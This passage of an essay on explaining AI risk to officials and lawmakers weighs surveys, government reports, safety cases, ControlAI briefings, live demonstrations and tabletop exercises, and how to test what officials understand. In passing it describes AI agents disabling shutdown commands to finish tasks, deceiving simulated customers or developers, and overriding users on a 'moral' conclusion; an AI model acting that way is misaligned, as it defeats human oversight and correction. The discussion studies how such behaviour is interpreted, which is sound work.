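The third version is accurate but long, so an adviser may shorten it. A median of 5% means that at least half of the researchers gave 5% or less and at least half gave 5% or more. In a briefing, a sceptic could truthfully cite only the first statement, and a campaigner only the second. To prevent this, the writer could supply the short version: "The typical AI researcher in a 2023 survey put the chance at about 5%, but some put it far higher."

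No one appears to have tested these three sentences on officials. Testers could give each official one sentence and ask what the typical researcher thought, whether most researchers agreed, and what the survey does not settle. Each official could then summarise the sentence for a colleague, who would answer the same questions. The colleague would be in the same position as a minister reading an adviser's one-page note.

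### Reports written for governments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest equivalent to the IPCC's reports and, like them, has a summary for policymakers. Its neutrality on policy suits officials who have to defend a decision to people with different politics. But the report does not give them a way to turn evidence into action, which Toma and Bell's respondents said they lacked.

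It is unclear whether anyone has measured what officials understand after reading the report or its summary. A summary for policymakers can still be hard to follow, and the graph that confused McMahon's interviewees came from one. If governments support a report or officials cite it often, that would show that they consider it authoritative, but not that an adviser who had read it could explain how a system acquires a goal that nobody intended.

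A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An executive or regulator might read a summary of one before deciding whether to allow a system's release. For these readers, Barrett and colleagues propose a diagram that rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the level of confidence, with a short written explanation.

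Barrett and colleagues favour pictures partly because research they cite found that people preferred graphs of probability distributions to numbers or words. But the format people prefer may not be the one they understand best. The two climate studies show that well-educated people can badly misread an unfamiliar graph, and in the study of student land managers, participants often misjudged which map had helped them most. Barrett and colleagues' own diagram is only a proposal, but they recommend testing such diagrams in randomised trials and keeping each diagram's designers out of the feedback rounds.

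Rating evidence and agreement separately would at least distinguish questions that a single number combines. An official who saw that a safety case had strong evidence but little agreement among outside reviewers could ask why, but wouldn't know what to ask about if given only "70% confident".

### Briefings of lawmakers

A person giving a briefing can find out what the listener has misunderstood and correct it, which a written report cannot do. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes García Martínez's meetings for the campaign group ControlAI between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. She briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians from different parties. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, about the same share in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She held another eight meetings with staff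 alone.

ControlAI says that since mid-2025 it has briefed more than 100 members and staff of the US Congress on the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI and the need to prohibit its development worldwide. That total includes staff, so it does not show how many elected politicians took part.

Both figures are the group's own claims about its work. They suggest that many politicians, or their advisers, are willing to hear about extinction, but they measure access and do not show what anyone could explain afterwards. Lawmakers who accept such a meeting may also be unusually interested in AI.

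A lawmaker's signature on a statement would be better evidence of agreement, but not of comprehension, because a politician may sign under pressure from voters or colleagues. A refusal doesn't show a lack of comprehension either, since a lawmaker who understands the argument may still think a worldwide prohibition is impossible to enforce.

Lawmakers' public statements are a little more informative. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on Rep. Min's website, describes a congressional subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026. One member worried that federal workers might be giving sensitive data to chatbots. Another asked whether it should be illegal for AI systems to use a person's likeness in pornography. A third feared that an AI system might prevent American forces from taking lethal action because it had reached a "moral" conclusion of its own.

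The third concern is the closest to loss of control, since the system would be acting against its users' wishes. The other two are about privacy and misuse. But the members were raising concerns, not answering questions about the argument, so someone who talked only about chatbots may have understood loss of control and considered it less urgent.

Few members of parliament would agree to take a test after a meeting, so a briefer could check their understanding by asking, "How would you explain this to a constituent who thinks we can just switch it off?" and noting which steps the answer includes. Someone who did not attend the meeting should score the notes, because a briefer who wants the meeting to have gone well may credit the lawmaker with more than they said.

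Researchers could also score speeches about AI in parliamentary records for the same steps, and compare lawmakers who had received a briefing with similar lawmakers still waiting for one. The comparison would be fairly strong if the campaign group chose at random whom to brief first. Staff write many speeches, though, so a good one might show only that an adviser had understood the argument.

### Live demonstrations

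In a live demonstration, officials watch an AI system find a weakness in a computer network, for example, or deceive a simulated customer. Seeing this makes the capability harder to dismiss as science fiction. But each demonstration shows only one case, and officials may not learn the general principle behind it.

When people watch an agent disable a shutdown command to finish a task, some may conclude that it wants to live, and others may suspect that its developers told it to finish no matter what. The behaviour alone does not rule out either explanation, just as a recording of the coin agent does not show what the agent was looking for.

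A presenter could repeat the demonstration but give the shutdown command after the agent has finished its task. If the agent accepts the command, a general wish to stay switched on becomes a less likely explanation. The presenter could also show the full instructions, so that officials can check whether anyone told the agent to resist. If the presenter asked officials to predict the second result before seeing it, they would have to use the explanation they had just heard, as students did in Harvard's active classes.

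The presenter should also say how often the behaviour occurs. An agent that disables the command in 1 of 200 runs can produce the same two-minute demonstration as an agent that disables it in 150 of them. Officials who see only that demonstration cannot tell which agent they are watching, and a decision about regulation may depend on the difference.

It is unclear whether anyone has compared officials' scored understanding after a demonstration with their understanding after a written account of the same behaviour.

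### Tabletop exercises

Officials can also act out a crisis in a tabletop exercise. In Intelligence Rising, for example, players take the roles of governments and AI companies and decide over several rounds how to develop and control increasingly powerful systems, while facilitators work out the consequences.

This format suits the parts of the argument that concern human decisions. A player in charge of a company may find that she would rather slow down but expects a competitor to continue. It is easier to read that companies race one another, but she may not see why sensible people would race until she faces the choice herself.

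Exercises are less suited to explaining how a system acquires an unintended goal. Facilitators usually have to present this as an event, for example by announcing that a new system has begun to deceive its developers. The players then practise responding to loss of control without having to understand its cause.

The game's rules also contain assumptions about the world. If they reward the company that builds a powerful system first and make agreements hard to check, most games will probably end in a race. Players may remember the race as something they saw happen, although the designers built it into the rules. Facilitators could run a second game with different rules, such as reliable inspections, and ask players to explain any difference in the result.

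Players' decisions are poor evidence of what they understand. Someone playing a reckless company may know exactly how dangerous her choices are, and someone playing a cautious government may only be following the role's instructions. Feedback forms have the same weakness as other self-ratings, and facilitators' recollections of what players realised cannot replace answers from the players themselves.

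A fair test of Intelligence Rising would randomly assign officials or their staff either to play the game or to spend the same time reading and discussing its scenario. Both groups would then consider a new case, with a different technology and different countries, and say which choices made the outcome worse, what each side could not have known, and what might have changed the result. There appears to be no well-known trial of this kind, so organisers' accounts of what players learned are best treated as claims.
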